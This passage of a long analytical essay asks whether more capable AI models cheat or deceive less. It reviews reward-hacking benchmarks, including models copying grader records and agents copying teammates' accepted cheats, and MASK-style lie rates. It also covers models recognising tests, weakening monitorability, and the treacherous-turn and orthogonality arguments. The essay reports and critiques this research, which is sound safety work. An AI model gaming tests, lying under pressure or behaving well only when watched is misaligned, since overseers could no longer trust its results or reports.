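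The products add up to 46.61, the squares of the first column of differences to 44.90, and the squares of the second column to 62.26. The correlation is therefore 46.61 / √(44.90 × 62.26) = 0.88.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other groups of models:

| Models | Number | Correlation | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.26 | −0.34 to 0.71 |
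| All except Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0.61 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0.88 | 0.00 to 0.99 |
| Anthropic | 4 | −0.41 | −0.98 to 0.91 |

Across all 13 models, the data fit anything from a moderate negative link to a strong positive one. Leaving out two Claude models more than doubles the correlation, but the only reason to leave them out is that they don't fit the trend. With only four models, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.95 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the −0.41 among Anthropic's four is no evidence of a real decline. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat related models as independent.

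Even the 0.88 correlation among OpenAI's five models may not reflect capability. GPT-4o contributes 29.28 of the 46.61 total, and it is the only one of the five that is not a reasoning model. Without it, the correlation among the remaining four drops to 0.63. The models that Thaman classes as mainly shaped by reinforcement learning are these four and R1-Zero, and the correlation across all five is −0.24.

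Cheating can also inflate the success rate, as it could in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. When o3 copied the records from the grader's folder, the attempt counted as both an exploit and a success on the benchmark, which raises the correlation.

Comparing models with similar success rates is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o1 both succeeded on about 86–87% of tasks, but their exploit rates were 0% and 6.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both succeeded on about 88%, with exploit rates of 0% and 11.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1-Zero had success rates within a percentage point of each other, but exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. Something other than capability accounts for most of these differences, most likely training.

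### Harder tasks and fewer loopholes

All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions of the tasks, with the average rising from 4.6% to 9.2%. The harder versions had two to ten times as much data, more distractions, and tighter limits on time and memory. An honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12, but cheating was no more difficult because Thaman left the loopholes unchanged.

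This is good evidence that need matters, since each model is compared with itself. The rises from zero to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be significant on their own, but 13 increases out of 13 would be very unlikely if difficulty made no difference. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that the hacking rate in text-based games also rose with difficulty for most of the five models it tested.

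Other researchers have found less cheating on harder problems. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models hacked less on a set of difficult programming problems than on an easier set, and Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImpossibleBench. Harder problems increase the need to cheat, but they can also make the hacks harder to carry out, which probably happened in both cases.

Thaman saw a similar change when he joined several steps into a chain. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps but jumped at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so a model can no longer confirm for itself that its work is right.

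Removing loopholes had a larger effect than making tasks harder. Thaman moved the grader's files out of reach, checked each step and tightened the format of the answers. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). (The 6.5% doesn't match the 4.6% average of the table, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

### Cheating that spreads between agents

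Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams that can read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how this arrangement affects cheating, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had similar rules against cheating and worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles, whose faulty tests can be passed only by cheating.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups used the same model and had the same rule against cheating, yet the gap between them is far wider than the gap between any two models in Thaman's table.

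Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that had been accepted, but 68% copied it when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

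Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label mattered. A cheat also shows them how to pass a test they could not pass honestly, which would explain why many copied cheats that had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

The cheating partly carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

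Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a cheater in the network does not always lead others to cheat.

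Models varied widely in how easily others influenced them. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated, but Anthropic's models in general may not be as resistant. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's hack. They also found that agents based on small models could lead stronger ones to cheat, so a capable model's cheating rate can depend partly on the agents it works with.

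### How training reinforces cheating

If a test passes fake solutions as well as honest ones, reinforcement learning can make both more common. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models found some exploits by chance, earned a reward and then used them more often. Models later trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more.

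A simplified calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to the reward it earns:

new odds of cheating = old odds × (average reward for cheating ÷ average reward for honest work)

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, cheating always earns full marks, and honest work earns them half the time. The odds of cheating then double every round, so after seven rounds the model cheats in 56% of its attempts. If honest work instead earns full marks 90% of the time, the model cheats in only 2% of its attempts after seven rounds. If the model never comes across the exploit, its cheating rate stays at zero.

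Greater capability therefore has two opposing effects on whether a model learns to cheat during training. A more capable model is more likely to discover a loophole, but it gains less from using one if it can usually solve the problem. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and some models learn to cheat much more readily than others.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, which the researchers had trained on examples of exploits. The models seemed about equally able to cheat, since each found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when asked to look for them. But they differed in how often they cheated without being asked. GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

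A later model can be both more capable and better behaved if its developer closes loopholes, rewards honest work or penalises the cheating it finds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 84.0% of Thaman's tasks and had an exploit rate of 3.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 solved more (86.2% and 88.5%) with no detected exploits. Changes in training probably account for much of the improvement, but Anthropic changed many things between these models, and we can't tell from the benchmark which ones mattered.

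A model may cheat less without losing the ability to cheat. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking in 40% of its attempts and then rewarded it only for passing the complete tests. The rate fell to 6% within 20 training steps and later to 3%. When questioned, however, the model could still explain how to exploit the old tests about as well as before. After the researchers brought those tests back, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

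## Testing whether more capable models deceive more

A model that gives a false answer may not know the truth, or it may know the truth and say something else. Tests of deception therefore need to measure separately whether a model knows the truth, whether it says what it believes, and whether it can deceive others successfully. Greater capability could affect each of these differently.

### Knowing the truth

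In an early test, larger models were less truthful mostly because of what they had learned, not because they were more willing to lie. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) asked models 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, on subjects such as health, law and politics. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The models had learned from web text, which repeats many misconceptions, and larger models imitated that text more closely.

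The trend later reversed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that *TruthfulQA* scores rise with size among even larger models. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that truthfulness scores are highly correlated with general capability, as are scores on around half of AI safety benchmarks. Measures of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, are negatively correlated with capability.

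A higher truthfulness score doesn't mean a model is more honest. A model that has learned the right answer to a question will usually give it when asked neutrally, even if it would readily lie in other circumstances.

### Comparing what a model believes with what it says

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, each of which works roughly like this:

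1. The researchers choose a statement that they can check, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%".
2. They ask the model about it three times in a neutral way. If the statement is either true or false, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. In a separate conversation, they give the model a reason to lie. For instance, they might ask it to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
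4. Another AI model works out what each answer implies about the original statement. If the answer under pressure contradicts the model's belief, it counts as a lie. If the two match, the answer counts as honest.

A model can also refuse to answer or avoid the point, which counts as evasion. In some examples the prompt supplies the facts, so the researchers skip the second step.

The honesty score does not depend on whether a model's answer is true. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5%, and still says so under pressure, counts as honest but inaccurate.

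Among the leading models, lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues then ranked 27 models by the computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.87, but they also tended to lie more often. The correlation between training computation and the honesty score, which is the share of examples on which a model did not lie, was −0.60.

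Their full results include seven sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5. The last column leaves out cases in which the model evaded the question or had no belief:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Evasion or no belief | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 51% |
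| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |

The lie rate roughly triples from the smallest model to the largest, mainly because the smallest model rarely took a clear position that contradicted or matched a stable belief. Among cases where models did take such a position, the share of lies rises more modestly, from 49% to 68%. The Llama 3.1 family shows no steady rise on this measure, with 56% at 8 billion parameters, 62% at 70 billion and 56% at 405 billion.

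The negative correlation with computation weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded examples on which a model had no belief, and also when they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied even once. When they made both changes, the correlation disappeared. In a forum post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but are not confident that it gets worse.

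### Why a reanalysis found the opposite

*Smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares scores from the MASK leaderboard with three tests of capability. This time the correlations were positive:

| Capability test | Models | Correlation with MASK score | 95% confidence interval | Correlation without Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 28 | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.50 | 0.32 |
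| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 26 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.70 | 0.58 |
| LiveBench (a mixture of tasks) | 24 | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.71 | 0.59 |

The post uses benchmark scores and the original paper uses training computation, so they measure different things. But the choice of models alone can also reverse the result. Ren and colleagues' sample included many small models, whereas most of the named models on the leaderboard are large commercial ones. Across the 32 models in Ren and colleagues' full results, a reader of their forum post calculated a correlation of −0.72 between accuracy and not lying. Among the 13 models with an accuracy above 70%, the correlation is 0.37. The confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.77, so this is not good evidence that more knowledgeable models lie less.

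Counting evasion as "not lying" can distort the correlation in either direction. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lie rate of the 32 models (13.1%), and so the best honesty score, but it also had the lowest rate of honest answers (13.9%). Small models like this one make honesty appear to fall with scale. Among newer models, the most capable might have learned to dodge awkward questions, which would make honesty appear to rise with capability.

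Models with similar honesty scores can differ widely in how often they answer honestly. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same score because they lied at similar rates (28.0% and 26.6% of cases), but Claude gave honest answers more than twice as often (47.6% compared with 21.6%). The reader who calculated the correlation of −0.72 got a weaker −0.57 after leaving out evasions and missing beliefs. Ren and colleagues replied that evasions should stay in the total because a model that always evades tells no outright lies, though they conceded that some evasions may mislead by omission.

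Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, estimates in *MASK* that about 25–35% of answers are evasive or lack an underlying belief. The top models now score about 96%. If that range applies to them, they answered honestly in only about 61–71% of cases.

The prompts may also favour newer models. According to Scale Labs, the prompt writers were trying to make particular 2024 models lie, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. A later model could score better simply because nobody tailored the prompts to its weaknesses.

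### Differences between companies

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post from June 2026, describes tests of seven newer models. Most still fitted the earlier pattern, in which honesty fell as computation rose, but two were much more honest than that pattern predicted. The post gives no figures and does not name the two models.

The leaderboard shows large gaps between capable models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% and DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 53%. Claude Opus 4, a larger model than Sonnet 4, scored 88%.

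Broader safety tests show a similar gap. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes an index that averages six tests of risky behaviour, including MASK. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for capability but ninth for safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second for capability and first for safety. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. Two models of similar capability can therefore differ greatly in honesty, probably because their developers trained them differently.

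### Skill at deceiving

A model can be good at deceiving people without often doing it. Researchers usually measure this skill by telling a model to deceive or by giving it a role that requires deception. Success on these tests is weak evidence of what the model would do unasked.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) compares 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the "imposter" in a game where players try to work out who is deceiving them. The more honest models tended to win less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.16). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.45. The tasks are also very different, because MASK uses isolated questions and the game takes many steps.

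The evidence is better that skill at deception rises with capability. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, describe earlier work in which models that were better at reasoning were also better at deceiving when told to. In one study that used a game like Mafia, the more capable models deceived more effectively.

### Bluffing without being told to

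Taylor and Bergen had 18 models play a simple game called Matching Pennies to see how often they would deceive without being told to. Each player chooses A or B. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first and sent the other player a message before that player chose. The prompt did not suggest lying, but a model that had chosen A could gain by saying it had chosen B.

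The researchers ran the game 144 times for each model, along with versions in which lying was less useful. In one, nobody could earn points. In another, the other player had already chosen, so the message could not affect the result. Every model misstated its choice in at least some versions. Eleven of the 18 did so significantly more often in the ordinary game than in the version without points, and 11 did so more often when the message could still influence the other player. The highest rate was about 50%.

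The models that did better on two reasoning tests changed their behaviour more between versions of the game. Across 17 models, the significant correlations between reasoning scores and the extra misstatements in the ordinary game were between 0.53 and 0.59. The extra misstatements are the difference between versions, not the overall rate of lying. A model that lied 40% of the time in every version would score zero, while one that lied 30% of the time when lying helped and never otherwise would score 30 points. Taylor and Bergen add that the more capable models also misstated their choices more often overall.

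Model size did not explain the pattern. Rates varied unpredictably across the sizes of Google's Gemma 3, which share most of their training recipe. Reasoning training seemed to matter more. The "thinking" version of Qwen 3 30B misstated its choice much more often than the ordinary version, and Magistral did so more often than Mistral Small, a similar model without reasoning training. But as with the two DeepSeek models in Thaman's benchmark, the models in each pair differed in more than one part of their training, so these comparisons do not prove that reasoning itself causes deception.

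This kind of deception may also not break any rule. People expect bluffing in poker, and a model may treat a competitive game the same way. When the prompt added "Remember that lying is morally wrong", eight of the 18 models deceived significantly less. GPT-4 Turbo stopped altogether, but Llama 3 70B continued at a fairly high rate.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning had the opposite effect. In moral dilemmas where honesty had a downside, models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first, and more often still when they reasoned for longer. The researchers suggest that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so a model that initially leans towards deception is likely to move away from it as it reasons.

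The two studies may disagree because models were rewarded for winning in one and asked for moral advice in the other. More reasoning could make a model better at finding whatever answer the situation seems to call for. Results on the MASK leaderboard are also mixed. Extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72% to 82%, but OpenAI's o3-mini had scores too close to tell apart at low, medium and high reasoning effort (50%, 49% and 47%).

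### Deception on ordinary logic questions

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) removed even the incentive to win. They gave 16 models logic puzzles about who can contact whom. Suppose Ann can contact Bill, and Carl can contact Dora, but nothing connects Bill to Carl. The hard question is whether Ann can reach Dora, and the easy one is whether Bill can contact Carl. The researchers made the puzzles harder by adding more people.

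They looked for two signs of deception. One is a contradiction, in which a model gets the hard question wrong but the related easy question right in the same conversation. The other is a consistent bias towards one kind of answer:

behaviour score = probability of (hard question wrong and easy question right)

intention score = log(probability of answering "yes" correctly ÷ probability of answering "no" correctly)

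They also asked each question in reverse to cancel out any preference for "yes" or "no". Both scores rose with difficulty for most models. Greater model capacity did not consistently lower them.

Honest mistakes could make a model seem deceptive on both measures. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, independently of each other. Its behaviour score would be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If it often overlooks missing links, it might also answer 80% of "yes" questions correctly but only 40% of "no" questions, which gives an intention score of log 2, or about 0.69.

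Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough alone, but argue that high values on both are strong evidence of deception. The example shows that this is not always true. More capable models usually make fewer reasoning mistakes, so a lower score would also be only weak evidence that such a model is more honest. Zhao and colleagues' measure of reward hacking has a similar problem.

### Role-play and errors by the judge

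Many MASK prompts give the model a role, such as a company's representative, so it may tell some lies because it is following instructions. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49* objected that capable models might be better at playing the role the prompt implies. If so, larger models would lie more partly because they are more obedient or better at acting.

Some evidence supports this objection. Scale Labs says that 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs. Ren and colleagues also found that adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by about 12 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 9 points for Llama 2 13B.

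But playing a role doesn't make the output harmless, since a false press release can still mislead readers. GPT-4o also seems to recognise many of its own lies. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked it about its earlier answers, its reports matched the benchmark's classifications 83.6% of the time.

Errors in the automated verdicts are another source of doubt. In a sample of 150 examples, these verdicts agreed with those based on human labels 86.4% of the time. A gap of one or two percentage points between models is therefore meaningless, but random errors could not produce the gap between 27% and 63%.

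A more systematic error is that MASK checks only one statement per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often lie about something else in the same conversation. When an AI judge read the whole conversation, it often found lies in answers that MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this matters less for comparing models than for identifying individual lies. But it would still distort the measured link between capability and deception if stronger models were more likely to mislead in ways that MASK doesn't check.

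Better judges may be hard to build. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect lies and found that they barely beat models without that training on new kinds of lie. Larger models were generally better detectors, though not at every step up in size. A weak judge may miss a strong model's most convincing lies and make the model look more honest than it is.

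The larger uncertainty is whether any of these tests predicts behaviour in ordinary use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for strategic deception as "weakly plausible", meaning it points towards deception but has serious limitations. They found no strong grounds for applying the results of any of the 19 studies to real-world use.

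### Models that suspect a test

Suppose a highly capable model scores 96% on MASK. This could mean that it is honest, or that it behaved well because it recognised the test. A less capable model might lie more only because it didn't realise it was being tested.

Models' internal activity seems to differ somewhat between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the classifier might be detecting differences in style that don't affect the models' behaviour.

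It is unclear whether this recognition grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a smooth increase across four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, with more sizes per family, and found no general trend. Within families, the signal either rose and fell or declined as size increased. It was also clearest in the late layers of smaller models but the early layers of larger ones, so measuring only some layers could make a change in location look like a change in strength.

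Some recent models say they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced this suspicion so often. Unvoiced suspicions may become harder to detect. Monitors usually read a model's actions and written reasoning, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

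Recognising a test is not enough to explain a high honesty score, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models of its time and still lied in 44% of cases on the leaderboard. Either it failed to recognise the tests despite its capability, or recognising them did not make it honest. Suspicion could even increase lying, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may treat lying as harmless role-play.

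To separate honesty from good behaviour under observation, researchers would need to vary how much a scenario looks like a test while keeping the reason to lie the same. If a model lied in 4% of the obvious tests and 30% of the realistic ones, its 96% honesty score on the obvious tests would mostly reflect the setting. If it lied in about 4% of both, honesty would be the better explanation, provided that the model found the realistic scenarios more convincing.

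## Judging what the comparison of people and AI models can show

Intelligent people commit less crime on average, so some people expect more intelligent AI to behave better. *Solace*, an essay on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), supports this view with Lewis Terman's 1925 study of more than 1,500 gifted children. On tests of trustworthiness and moral stability, the average nine-year-old in the study scored like a typical 14-year-old. The children had low crime rates as adults.

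People seem to make the inference naturally, even if they have never seen such data. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two of them, participants rated an AI system before and after reading about a breakthrough that rapidly increased its intelligence. After reading about it, they rated the system as more moral, although they also thought it more dangerous.

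### What the argument needs

The best version of the argument is about moral reasoning. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, explains that someone who is better at reasoning and learning should, other things being equal, also reason better about morality and know more about it. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception.

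To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument needs four claims:

1. Among people, greater intelligence goes with better behaviour.
2. Intelligence itself causes much of the difference.
3. It does so in ways that also work in AI models.
4. The effect continues at levels of ability that no human has reached.

The claim about people's behaviour is well supported for violent crime, but morality covers more than crime. In discussing prisoners' low average IQ, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2012) points to the great deal of selfish and damaging behaviour in fields such as politics, little of which leads to prison.

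The historical examples are weaker evidence than the crime data. Many leading scientists of the 1930s were Jewish or lived in countries that went to war with Germany, so they needed no special moral insight to oppose Hitler. Two German winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were ardent Nazis. Terman's gifted children probably differed from other children in family background, which could explain some of their good behaviour.

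The comparison of Swedish brothers suggests that intelligence may cause part of the difference in crime, but it doesn't prove it.

### Whether the causes carry over to AI

Intelligence could deter crime by giving people more to lose. Suppose a trainee accountant and a temporary clerk can each steal $5,000, with a 10% chance of losing their job for it. Losing the job would cost the accountant $300,000 in future earnings and the clerk $20,000. The expected cost of the theft is therefore $30,000 for the accountant and $2,000 for the clerk. Only the clerk can expect to profit from stealing, even if the two are equally honest.

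An AI model has no career, savings or family, so greater capability does not give it more of these to lose. Developers can penalise cheating in training, but the penalty changes the model's behaviour directly, whether or not the model fears it. A model that did anticipate penalties might behave well only when it expected developers to be watching.

The explanation that those who can succeed honestly have less need to cheat does apply to models as well as people. However, users tend to give more capable models harder work, so these models' need to cheat may not fall in practice.

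Moral understanding may carry over as well, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini for the point that language models consistently show high moral understanding, which makes them less prone to exploit badly specified goals. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws its test cases from science fiction, reports that a model understood ethics and human intentions, and treats this as evidence that general intelligence naturally brings common sense.

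But an agent can understand a rule without caring about it. On the MASK benchmark, many models contradicted their neutral answers when they were put under pressure. Philosophers disagree about whether moral knowledge is enough to motivate anyone. Myers and Everett trace one view back to Socrates, who held that nobody knowingly does wrong. Some modern philosophers similarly argue that moral reasons motivate any rational agent who is aware of them. Others follow David Hume, who argued that facts about how the world is cannot by themselves settle how it ought to be. On Hume's view, greater intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't give it better ones. The lying models are some evidence for this view, although an opponent could reply that the models lack real moral understanding.

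### The two bodies of evidence point by point

The studies of people and of AI models also differ in almost everything that affects rule-breaking:

| | Studies of people | Studies of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers compare | Members of one species | Products of different companies, or versions of one product |
| Range of ability | Mostly IQs between about 75 and 125 | From models that struggle with short programs to models that do a day's skilled work |
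| Shared upbringing or training | Brothers share parents and usually a home | Models from one base share early training, but their post-training often differs |
| Punishment | Fines, prison, lost jobs and lost friends | Low scores in training, retraining or withdrawal from use |
| Opportunity | Varies with a person's job, friends and neighbourhood | Depends on the files, tools and internet access that testers provide |
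| Need | Rarely measured; probably higher for people with low pay or poor grades | Depends on how hard the task is for each model |
| Detection | Most offences never reach a court | Testers have full records of what a model did, but monitors miss some cheating and models may recognise a test |
| What counts as a rule | Mostly laws and long-standing customs | Instructions or a designer's intentions, which change from test to test |

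The differences in training matter most. Myers and Everett note growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. A developer could therefore weaken or reverse the pattern by training its next model differently. Even with continued effort, progress isn't always steady. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved slightly less well in alignment tests than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. (A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend.)

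The rules broken in the human and AI studies also differ, which makes the results harder to compare. Most of the strong human evidence concerns violence, which has little in common with editing a test file. Misconduct at work is a closer match for reward hacking, and the largest meta-analysis of it found almost no link with intelligence. School cheating is also fairly close. Brighter pupils usually cheat less, but they also have less need to cheat.

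### The orthogonality thesis

The argument from human intelligence appears to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. The thesis holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

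*General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, a highly intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid would have a reason to become less intelligent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more practical version of the thesis, which is that making an AI system very good at achieving goals does not guarantee that it will have any particular goal, such as human welfare.

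Lower crime among intelligent people doesn't refute the thesis in this form. As Myers and Everett point out, intelligence and morality can be correlated in practice even if the thesis is true. The thesis is only that other combinations are possible, and one brilliant murderer is enough to show that high intelligence can go with bad behaviour.

In online debates, critics object that this makes the thesis too weak to be interesting, since hardly anyone believes the correlation is perfect. On a stronger version, the link is too weak to count on a superintelligent AI having human-like values by default. The critics argue that research on IQ and crime is evidence against this stronger version, and that people worried about AI have largely ignored that research.

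One defender answered with an analogy. Large rockets such as the Saturn V explode less often than start-ups' smaller ones, and the very small rockets used in war explode routinely, but nobody would conclude that a rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V must be safe. The critic replied that large rockets are safer because their builders spend more on testing, since an explosion would cost more. Nobody tests intelligent people's brains more thoroughly than other people's, so anyone who accepts the strong thesis for AI still has to explain why it seems to fail for humans.

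This is a fair demand, but there are plausible explanations. Intelligent people often have more to lose and less need to break the law. Evolution may also have tied human intelligence to particular values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values, and that this makes the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. But AI models did not evolve, and evolved values include greed and aggression as well as kindness, so the argument gives little assurance that an AI model's values would be good for people.

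Others in these debates point out that humans are a tiny sample of all possible minds and are unusually similar to one another. A correlation among humans may reflect how human brains vary more than it reflects intelligence in general.

The rocket analogy fits AI better than it fits people. If the most capable models behave well, it may be because their makers put the most effort into testing and training them. Future models would then be safe only if that effort continued and still worked on them.

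### Extrapolating beyond the human range

A formula fitted to human data will produce an answer for any IQ, even one far outside the range of the data. An IQ of 250 is 20 stanine points above the average, so the formula from the Swedish study gives a violent conviction rate of Φ(−1.60 − 3.80) = Φ(−5.40), or about one in 30 million. Nobody in the study scored anywhere near 250. IQ also ranks people against other people, so it has no clear meaning for a machine that outperforms everyone.

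The trend could reverse. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from a 2014 book, imagines a future in which self-driving cars have fewer accidents and military robots kill fewer bystanders as their software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. But Bostrom suggests that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls such a reversal a "treacherous turn".

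Bostrom describes two ways an AI system that behaves well at first could become harmful as it grows more capable. A system with harmful goals might cooperate while it is weak and act on those goals once nobody can stop it. Alternatively, a system might find a new way to achieve the goal it always had. For example, a system with the goal of making its sponsor happy might begin by being helpful and charming, but a more intelligent version might find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

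This is a thought experiment, so it can show that a good record might mislead but not how likely that is. The traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues provides small-scale evidence that an agent's behaviour can change suddenly when it finds a new strategy.

There is less reason to expect that a system hiding its goals will suddenly turn. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that the company's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were not skilled enough to hide harmful goals reliably across so much use, so any such goals should have produced warning signs. Anthropic saw no such signs. The update gives this argument less weight for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the gain in capability was larger than between earlier releases. A gradual series of models offers more chances to catch a problem early than a sudden jump does.

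### Whether intelligent agents are less coherent

The paperclip scenario depends on a highly intelligent machine pursuing one goal consistently. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein challenged this assumption in 2023 with his "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal explains less of what they do. If he is right, very capable AI systems would be more likely to cause accidents than to carry out a harmful plan.

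Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking volunteers to rank 60 AI models, living things, people and organisations. One group ranked them by intelligence and another by coherence. Within each category, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The survey measured the opinions of only 14 volunteers, all researchers whom Sohl-Dickstein knew. It may also have measured simplicity. A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein's post about the survey, notes that he treats a thermostat as extremely coherent. A thermostat's goal is easier to describe than a person's goals, but people are much better at getting what they want.

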